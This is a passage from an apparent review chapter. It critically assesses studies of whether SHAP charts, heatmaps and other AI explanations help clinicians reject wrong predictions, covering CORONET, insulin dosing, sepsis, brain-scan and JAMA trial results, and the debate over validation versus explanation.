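*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied CORONET, a working tool that scores patients who have both cancer and COVID-19 from 0 to 3 and recommends hospital admission for scores above 1. In an online questionnaire, 23 health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. They saw the score and recommendation for every patient. For the last five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot that placed the patient among earlier patients with known outcomes.

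This study compares a forecast alone with the same kind of forecast plus an explanation. But all participants saw the same patients in the same order, so any effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effects of practice, fatigue and differences between the patients.

CORONET's recommendation was wrong for one patient in each half. It advised discharging both, although each needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong advice when they saw the score alone, and 11 (48%) did when they also saw the explanation. This difference may not show that the explanation helped, because it is only four people and the two results are for different patients. When the recommendation was right, nearly nine in ten decisions were correct.

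The explanation also probably could not have exposed the error. CORONET assesses the severity of COVID-19 and does not account for cancer emergencies. A bar chart can show how much each input contributed to the score, but it has no bar for a factor the model leaves out. Feature attributions in general may help a clinician notice that a model has relied on a bad input, but the clinician has to notice a missing input without their help.

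The time participants took is only suggestive. When they agreed with CORONET, they took a median of 38 seconds per patient with the explanation and 48 without it. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with it and 61 without. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreements, and take the slower disagreements as evidence that explanations reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking. However, participants always saw the explanations after practising on five patients, which could account for the faster decisions, and the slowdown when they disagreed was not significant (p = 0.17).

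The explanation made no significant difference to participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding either, but individual responses changed in both directions. With the explanation, 26% found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions and 26% found it less helpful, while 22% felt more reassured and 35% felt less reassured. Yet 20 of the 23 participants had said beforehand that they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. The median time to complete the questionnaire was 16 minutes, though the researchers had expected it to take about 30.

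### Ten clinicians and fifty wrong forecasts

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found even more agreement with wrong forecasts. They recruited ten clinicians from a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each clinician reviewed the cases of ten real patients who had come to that hospital with COVID-19, along with a model's forecast of whether each patient would be admitted or sent home. The first five forecasts were right and the last five were wrong. The clinicians knew that some forecasts were wrong, but not which ones.

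On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the forecasts. Of the 100 judgements, 50 were about wrong forecasts. The clinicians must have agreed with the forecast in at least 36 of those 50 (72%), even if they agreed with every correct forecast.

But a "wrong" forecast in this study is one that differs from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic. Doctors at the time may have admitted someone who could safely have gone home, in which case a clinician who agrees with the model may be right. Two clinicians thought aloud, and their comments suggest that many of the wrong forecasts concerned borderline patients. None of the clinicians in the study gave a decision before seeing the forecast, and none worked without explanations. Some of the 72% would have reached the same answer unaided, but the study can't show how many.

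The two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the forecasts, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80%. These groups are too small to generalise from, but a hospital shouldn't assume that sceptical clinicians will catch the errors.

The clinicians saw three explanations for every patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that can be read as a set of if-then rules, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the features and the outcome depend on one another. Overall, they liked SHAP best. The infectious disease specialists preferred it 72% of the time and the emergency doctors 44%. One emergency doctor liked that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use.

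The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that clinicians may over-rely on SHAP because it is easy to read, and that the effort of reading a tree may reduce over-reliance. This is worth testing, but their experiment can't test it because the clinicians said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record a decision before and after each explanation.

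They also report perfect fidelity for the SHAP explanations, because the explanations matched the model's prediction in all 50 cases. SHAP attributions add up to the prediction by construction, so they would pass this check even if they credited the wrong features.

### Where doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which 19 intensive-care doctors wore glasses that recorded where they were looking. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour. A large screen then showed doses supposedly recommended by an AI, together with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the recommended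 doses dangerously high or low.

The doctors' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was dangerous, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times with dangerous advice and 75 times with safe advice. That is not a clear difference, although 19 doctors were too few to rule one out.

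The doctors' final noradrenaline doses were much further from the dangerous recommendations (0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than from the safe ones (0.04). Part of this gap is automatic, because an extreme dose is already further from what any doctor would prescribe. Their final fluid doses were no further from the dangerous recommendations (155 ml per hour) than from the safe ones (171).

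Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not clearly protect doctors from bad advice. They had little chance to, because they were identical in the safe and dangerous versions of each case. Only the recommended dose changed, so it was the sensible thing for doctors to check. A fairer test would generate each explanation from the faulty recommendation it accompanies and add a group that sees no explanations. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the explanations constant to avoid needing many more groups.

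The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings were unrelated to where they looked. The explanation they rated lowest, at 1.4, listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. Relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than any other explanation, and nearly twice as much as the ranked list of features. It also contained more text, which takes longer to read. A hospital that tracks clinicians' gaze or counts their clicks on an explanation could easily mistake slow reading for interest.

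### A clinical explanation against a SHAP chart

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, because one of its displays showed only results. The others added a SHAP chart or gave a clinical explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on six written cases for each display, before and after seeing the system's output. The researchers counterbalanced the design by varying the arrangement so that practice would not favour one display.

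The clinicians accepted the system's advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with results only or with results and SHAP. Those who rated their trust, their satisfaction and the system's usability higher also tended to accept more of the advice.

Clinicians appear more likely to follow a system when they are given an explanation in medical terms than when they are given a bar chart of attributions. But they can accept more of a system's advice while making fewer correct decisions, as in the hypothetical trial in the previous section.

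If each case had an agreed answer, researchers could also compare the decisions recorded before and after the advice to count how many changes were for the better. A display that persuades more clinicians would probably lead to more changes, both for better and for worse.

A clinical explanation can also persuade people without telling them anything about the model. Suppose a display recommends ordering two units of blood because the patient is anaemic and the operation often causes heavy bleeding. Most surgeons would find that convincing, even if the model had based its recommendation on the patient's age and the name of the hospital. Before using such an explanation, a hospital should ask whether the software derives it from the attributions or from general medical knowledge. In the second case, it may still be good advice, but it can't help anyone judge the model's prediction.

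### Insulin doses with sound and faulty explanations

In the three-round insulin study from the previous section, He and colleagues measured whether decisions improved. The clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| What clinicians saw | Average distance from the specialists' dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
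| Patient's record | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and suggested dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, suggested dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The total improvement of 0.25 units was significant, but neither the 0.13 gained with the suggested dose nor the 0.12 gained with the explanation was significant on its own. The share of doses close to the specialists' also rose only slightly when the explanation was added, from 81.9% to 84.8%. Some of this may have been due to practice. The study by He and colleagues therefore supports the claim that the whole system helped, but not that the explanation did.

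The clinicians' confidence increased more clearly than their accuracy. It rose by 0.61 points when they saw the suggested dose and by a further 0.70 when they saw the explanation. If the explanation barely improved accuracy, it made them more confident in doses that were hardly better, which may make them slower to recheck a wrong dose.

The four junior clinicians improved significantly and the four senior ones did not. That doesn't establish that the two groups improved by different amounts, especially with four people in each, though people with less experience plausibly have more to gain.

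Unusually, specialists helped to shape the explanations in this study. To produce them, He and colleagues used a measure related to the Shapley value that also credits pairs of features. Specialists reviewed the results, and the researchers turned the specialists' objections into penalties that pushed the attributions towards accepted medical knowledge.

In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3 the previous day, and the glucose level after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose. He and colleagues considered that wrong, because a rise in glucose after a cut in insulin calls for more insulin. In the revised explanation, the combination raised the recommended dose.

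But the revision changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model did lower the dose in response to that combination, the original explanation revealed a fault and the revised one hid it. The features that specialists chose as important overlapped more with the revised top ten than with the original (80.6% against 58.6%). That is expected when specialists have helped write the rules, and it doesn't show that the revised explanations describe the model more accurately. A hospital offered explanations that experts have "aligned" in this way should first run the planted-feature test on them.

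For ten cases, the clinicians unknowingly saw the shuffled explanations described in the previous section. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations, because the shuffled lists should have worked equally well if any list of features had been enough to reassure them.

The suggested doses came from the same model as before, so the faulty explanations must have made clinicians less accurate, less confident or both. The combined benefit score can't show which. Losing confidence would be a healthy reaction to a nonsensical explanation, but moving away from a good dose could harm the patient.

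The evidence on whether people notice bad explanations is mixed. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explained advice influenced people more than unexplained advice, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. The insulin study's result may differ because experts had screened its shuffled explanations, so the clinicians saw obvious nonsense. A perturbation artefact is more likely to be a plausible feature with too large an attribution, and the insulin study doesn't show whether clinicians would notice that.

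### Ratings and rankings in Wisconsin and Chicago

In a July 2026 preprint, Brown and colleagues compared attributions with two other kinds of explanation. Their 39 nurses and physicians saw five patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, they saw three explanations in random order: an attribution list from integrated gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule. According to one rule, the patient would remain in the high-risk group as long as lactate, delivered oxygen, breathing rate and heart rate all stayed above certain values.

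After each explanation, participants rated how much they agreed that it had increased their trust in the prediction, on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding the model. These differences were statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a point. When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

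The study also measured what participants did. Before seeing any explanation, they ranked the five features that most strongly indicated that the patient was at risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed the rank of 0.81 features after an attribution list, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual.

The study's design may explain some of the lead for attributions. The attribution lists showed an average of 5.6 features, while the other two explanations involved about 3.8 each, so the lists offered more material for a revision. Participants also had to produce a ranked list, which is the form an attribution already has. Counterfactuals might have done better on a task such as deciding what would have to improve before the patient was out of danger.

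The small number of changes is also hard to interpret. Participants made their first ranking from a table of 13 of the model's 55 features, and the table included only features that at least one explanation used. It had therefore already drawn participants' attention to these features, which left less for the explanations to change.

Brown and colleagues found that explanations sometimes change which features clinicians consider important. They write that their findings demonstrate that explanations can improve clinicians' decision-making, but participants made no decisions about the patients' care. There was also no correct ranking, so a revision could have been an improvement or a mistake.

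All five patients were at high risk. The researchers took records from the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some values to raise the risk further, and had a clinician confirm that the patients seemed to be in danger. The study could therefore only show increased trust in alerts that looked right. A hospital would also need to know how clinicians respond to false alarms, because a list that makes every alert more convincing would increase trust in the false ones too.

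The study is more informative about preferences. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 wanted more than one kind of explanation shown together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so they make fewer decisions that an explanation could inform.

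### Small samples and missing patient outcomes

Most of these experiments involved very few clinicians, as is typical. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical tools. The studies typically included fewer than 25 clinicians, even though the review covered only papers from highly ranked conferences and journals. More than 80% tested methods that are applied to a model after it is trained, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but often also required more mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason.

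A sample of that size can detect only large effects. Suppose 24 clinicians each judge ten patients, five with an explanation and five without, and get about three-quarters of them right. Under the assumptions in the previous section, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points. It would usually miss a 5-point rise or fall in accuracy. The non-significant results for CORONET and insulin dosing are therefore compatible with either modest benefit or modest harm. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference can pass the threshold.

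None of the experiments in this section measured what happened to patients. The clinicians worked with replayed records, written cases or a mannequin. The Shanghai hospital where He and colleagues work has used their insulin system since December 2022, but their test of its explanations also used past records.

The same gap exists in anaesthesia research. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, searched two medical databases for work published up to March 2026. They report that no prospective trial has compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery, though their search was targeted rather than exhaustive and may have missed one.

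The predictions themselves have been tested in outcome trials. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which care guided by algorithms was associated with better outcomes in several randomised trials. They add that clinicians act on readings from pulse oximeters and depth-of-anaesthesia monitors without an explanation of how the device produced each number, because they have enough evidence that the readings are useful. Similar evidence could justify using a forecast that comes without an explanation.

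In their 2017 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues called for prospective trials of Prescience during live operations. Such a trial should include anaesthetists who see the forecast without the explanation, because in the replayed operations the forecast alone was more accurate than the anaesthetists who saw both.

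## What clinicians did with highlighted images

Most of the controlled experiments on explanations use medical images. Images are attractive partly because investigators can often check the answer, for example against a laboratory's examination of the tumour, so they know which predictions were wrong. These studies are less useful for choosing a ward alert because they mostly concern diagnosing a condition the patient already has, rather than forecasting what will happen.

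Heatmaps also differ from lists of features because they show where in the image to look but not what the model found there, whereas a line such as "breathing rate 30" states the finding. But a radiologist can immediately check whether anything is wrong in the coloured patch, which should, if anything, make a model's mistakes easier to catch. The results are therefore indirect evidence about bar charts, but better evidence than most of the studies of risk scores provide.

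### Heatmaps on biased predictions

The largest of these experiments, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, was a randomised trial with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 US states. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. The investigators ran the trial because regulators had begun to call for explanations as a protection against model errors, and nobody had established that explanations provide that protection.

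Each clinician was due to see nine cases. Two had no AI input, and accuracy on these was 73.0%. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heatmaps (226). The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

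| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The investigators concluded that heatmaps did not reduce the harm from biased predictions. They estimated that clinicians shown biased predictions were 2.3 points more accurate with heatmaps than without them, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy, or made it slightly worse. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would still have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

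Both estimates in the trial favour heatmaps, so it isn't evidence that they do harm. With the standard model, the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap by about two-thirds. Under the assumptions in the section on trial design, detecting even a three-point gain would take about 560 clinicians in each group.

Clinicians' accuracy depends more on how often the model is biased than on whether they see heatmaps. If the figures are taken at face value, predictions alone would lower overall accuracy once the bias affected more than about one patient in five. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three, but the intervals are too wide for a hospital to rely on that difference.

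### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and a brain scan

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues followed individual decisions step by step in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, whereas the JAMA trial compared groups of clinicians. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to read up to 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The doctors had to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from grades II and III. For each scan, they gave an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing a heatmap.

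The heatmaps were real feature attributions. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to their model. (SmoothGrad did less well in some of the tests described earlier, including ROAR.)

Doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, so a doctor who copied its predictions would have done about as well as the average doctor who also saw the heatmaps.

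These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, but the two can be separated using the paper's counts of 759 decisions.

| What the doctors had seen | Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 86% | 56% |
| Scan and prediction | 91% | 47% |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 92% | 48% |

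The AI's wrong predictions led the doctors to abandon eight correct answers, and the heatmaps did almost nothing to reverse this. Before seeing the heatmap, the doctors gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 47 decisions. They corrected three of these after seeing it, but in two other cases they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

The heatmaps led to 13 changed decisions in total, four of them (31%) for the worse. Of the 44 changes that followed the prediction, eight (18%) were for the worse. With such small numbers, the true rates could be the same. Doctors changed fewer than 2% of their answers after seeing a heatmap, and this finding is clearer than any difference between the two rates.

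The study design probably contributed to this. The doctors had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap, and those who had just confirmed an answer had little reason to change it. They might have reacted more strongly, in either direction, if they had seen the prediction and heatmap together.

Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the heatmaps, which included no reasons, context or description of clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. The doctors rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own judgement, giving an average of 6.1 out of 10. A closer match did not guarantee a correct prediction. In two of the paper's examples, the heatmap for a correct prediction scored 3.1 and the one for an incorrect prediction scored 4.1.

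The doctors also said, for each scan, whether they wanted to see an explanation. Two-thirds wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. A doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI won't disagree with it, so if clinicians have to click to see an explanation, they may not open it when it could prevent an error.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a far more impressive result from a much smaller study. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, they may have improved because they had already read the same images. A heatmap centred on a nodule also shows that the model has found something suspicious and where it is, which could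 have helped the radiologists even if the heatmap explained nothing.

### Outlines, matching images and written reasons

Several studies often cited in this debate tested explanations that were not feature attributions. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) used an outline of the tumour as the highlight. One network traced the tumour and another classified the image as healthy, benign or malignant, so the outline did not necessarily show what the diagnosis was based on.

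The 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, read five sets of ten breast images. The first set came without AI. The second added the AI's diagnosis, the third added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the fourth added the outline, and the fifth divided the outline into areas of low and high confidence. Accuracy was about 74% both with the diagnosis alone and with probabilities added. It fell by about seven points with either kind of outline, and both falls were statistically significant.

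All the clinicians saw the sets in this order and had read 30 images before the first outline appeared, so fatigue could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The fall was less than one extra mistake per clinician in each set of ten. Over-reliance on the AI is a less likely explanation, because the outlines did not make the clinicians agree with it more. In the last set they agreed with it slightly less, found it harder to understand and took longer. The AI was right about 81% of the time in testing, so some clinicians may have rejected a correct diagnosis because the outline looked wrong.

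In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations based on resemblance between images. Their model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of training images. The display showed the matching parts, with heatmaps. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training in obstetrics) judged 65 images in each of three stages.

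The participants' average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. They were judging age by eye, which their training had not covered, so they may have been more willing to defer to the model than they would be in their normal work.

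Individual results also differed widely. Average agreement with the model barely changed, from 70% to 73%, but one participant went from 49% to 98% after seeing the explanations and another went from 97% to 69%. These changes are too large to dismiss as chance. Two other participants agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some participants' errors grew when they had explanations, but small increases may be chance, because unaided errors varied by about 20 days from image to image, which leaves each person's average over 65 images uncertain by two or three days.

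In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of skin disease by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), they compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: similar images, heatmaps, and text from a large language model. Clinicians performed best with the prediction alone.

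That finding is weaker than it sounds. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had the explanation. These figures concern fluent prose about a picture, so they are poor evidence for or against heatmaps, let alone a chart of blood values.

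Clinicians may also judge an explanation mainly by whether they agree with the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. But trust averaged 7.6 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. Showing clinicians that the AI was uncertain did not change their trust, which averaged 7.0 for both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, even though low confidence is a good reason for caution.

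Clinicians can also lose accuracy by trusting AI too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a crossover trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on head CT scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The clinicians lost more accuracy by overriding correct advice than by following wrong advice. This is partly to be expected, because the AI was wrong in only 20% of cases, so they had four times as many chances to override correct advice as to follow wrong advice.

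With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. This figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the annotations, since correct advice alone would also have improved accuracy. It also excludes cases where the AI was wrong.

### What 51 imaging studies add up to

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used attributions, most often heatmaps. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight studies to be at low risk of bias. The review's total of 861 clinicians includes 118 participants from one study who had no medical expertise. The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome directly.

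| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians' ratings are clearly favourable, but ratings can be an unreliable measure even of understanding. The review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation.

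The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because the review counts improvements that came from the AI's prediction as benefits of explanations. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction.

The safety results are mixed partly because so few studies examined safety. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that attributions may make over-reliance worse, but neither of the two negative studies they cite supports this. In the Pavia study from the previous section, every clinician saw the explanations, so the study can't show that explanations caused clinicians to agree with wrong forecasts. In the breast-imaging experiment, accuracy fell but agreement didn't rise.

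Better evidence on over-reliance comes from an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical information reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The reviewers discuss this experiment but excluded it from their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. They omit the JAMA trial, which had more than half as many participants as all 51 studies combined, and say that the field has no randomised controlled trials.

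Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples or clinical concepts. The two positive safety results came from such displays. One, tested with ten clinicians, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other, tested with 16, showed similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both prompt the reader to weigh alternatives, which could plausibly prevent automatic agreement, but the samples are tiny. The strongest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, who preferred altered images showing what would have changed the prediction. They had no medical expertise, so their preferences are weak evidence about clinicians.

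Work on prostate MRI shows the same difficulty. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly and complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In a separate study, seven readers responded well to an interactive system whose explanations used clinical concepts. The concepts may explain the better response, but a more accurate model or a better interface could also explain it.

### A tool in two emergency departments

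Hardly any of this research took place during real care. The review found four studies in live or nearly live settings and emphasises one from the first wave of COVID-19, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020). In that study, emergency doctors at two academic hospitals in Southern California saw a coloured version of each chest X-ray beside the original in their usual software.

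The coloured images that Ud Din and colleagues call Grad-CAM heatmaps showed the probability of pneumonia, and the algorithm had learned from 22,000 annotations by radiologists. The images were therefore the model's prediction drawn on the X-ray, rather than an attribution explaining some other output.

The review also reports that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, but the study's design can't establish that. Carlile and colleagues ran an observational study and briefly surveyed the physicians about how easy the tool was to use and whether it had affected their decisions. The answers show only what the physicians believed influenced them, and with no randomised comparison, nobody knows what they would have diagnosed without the tool.

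Albert Hsiao, one of the investigators, was more positive about what appears to be the same tool. He said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that emergency doctors had found the algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients, which surprised the team. His comment is still an opinion about the tool as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the tool changed nothing. Another of the four studies, on narrowed arteries in the neck, reported better diagnosis at three centres.

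### Whether less experienced clinicians benefit more

The evidence that junior clinicians benefit most is much clearer for AI predictions than for explanations. Among the neurosurgeons, residents and fellows gained more from the AI's prediction than attending neurosurgeons did, but the heatmap changed few decisions in either group.

Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations could help people who weren't specialists in the task but did not significantly improve specialists' performance. In their own study, age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The only useful sign was that participants who afterwards said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved. With ten participants and many possible predictors, this pattern may be due to chance, and in Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis study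 such ratings were unrelated to behaviour. A hospital also could not use the ratings to choose which staff should see explanations, because staff can give them only after seeing the explanations.

The skin study also included people with no medical training. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. HospiMedica reports that laypeople improved largely because they deferred to the AI, and that clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The comparison between the two groups isn't exact, because the laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

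Medical training only partly protects clinicians from a model's errors. The clinicians in the JAMA trial regularly care for patients like those in the written cases, but the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Juniors may gain the most from a correct prediction and also be the least able to recognise a wrong one, so their average accuracy can improve even if they do worse on the patients the model gets wrong.

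## Deciding what to put on the screen

Clinicians say they want to see reasons alongside a prediction, but in most experiments so far, showing reasons did little to help them reject wrong predictions. Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should show attributions at all.

### Validate the forecast or explain it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that failures of current explanation methods can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explanations and recommend instead that the model be rigorously validated on both the developers' own data and outside data. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also caution against requiring explanations computed after the fact. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s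 pros ‘not what they appear’*, they call what readers gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because the black box still makes the prediction and the reader only feels better informed.

Validation measures how often the forecast is right, which is what a hospital most needs to know. The results with Prescience and the neurosurgeons fit this argument, since the prediction alone could account for nearly all of the improvement. Doctors already use some forecasts that come without reasons. Abgrall and colleagues cite the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial tool that forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pulse wave and whose output has no simple physiological explanation.

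Clinical validation measures average performance, so a hospital may know that its alert was right 80% of the time last year and still not know whether tonight's alert comes from a slipped oxygen probe. Patients and staff habits also change after validation. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control over AI, and that research on explanations is the main tool against it.

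Attributions can show that a model relies on a feature such as priests' visits, but this is a better argument for giving them to the people who maintain the model than for showing them on the ward. An analyst can remove the feature before any clinician sees a forecast, whereas a nurse who sees "priest's visit" on an alert can only discount that one alert. A hospital can therefore use attributions to audit its model without putting them on the bedside screen.

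Another argument is that clinicians need reasons to contest a forecast. Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. An attribution can point to a faulty input, such as the slipped probe's reading, but not to something the model leaves out, as with CORONET. A plain table of inputs would contain the same reading, but a nurse might not notice it among 55 features. Clinicians can also contest a forecast by examining the patient, even if they don't know the reasons for the forecast. A trial could test the argument by planting faulty readings in some cases and counting how many the clinicians catch with and without the attribution.

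Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can read directly. A simple example is a score that adds, say, two points for fast breathing and three for low blood pressure. The screen can then show the whole calculation, so the display can't misrepresent the model, and the software doesn't need substitute values for missing features.

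Abgrall and colleagues report that the difference in accuracy between readable and complex models is often minimal on structured medical data. The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and in the 1990s pneumonia project the neural network did beat logistic regression. A buyer can ask the supplier to run both kinds on the hospital's own records, set to give the same number of false alarms. If the complex model catches 80 of every 100 deteriorating patients and the readable one catches 78, the readable model misses two more patients in every 100.

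Readability doesn't solve the causal problem, since the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was readable too. It also doesn't guarantee that people will find a model's mistakes. Abgrall and colleagues report that practitioners seem less able to identify and correct major errors in models that highlight explainability, possibly because they have too much information to take in.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines efforts to make sure the model works for new patients and to get the best decisions from clinicians and the model together. Hospitals can measure both outcomes, so they can settle much of this dispute with local tests.

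### The alternatives and their evidence

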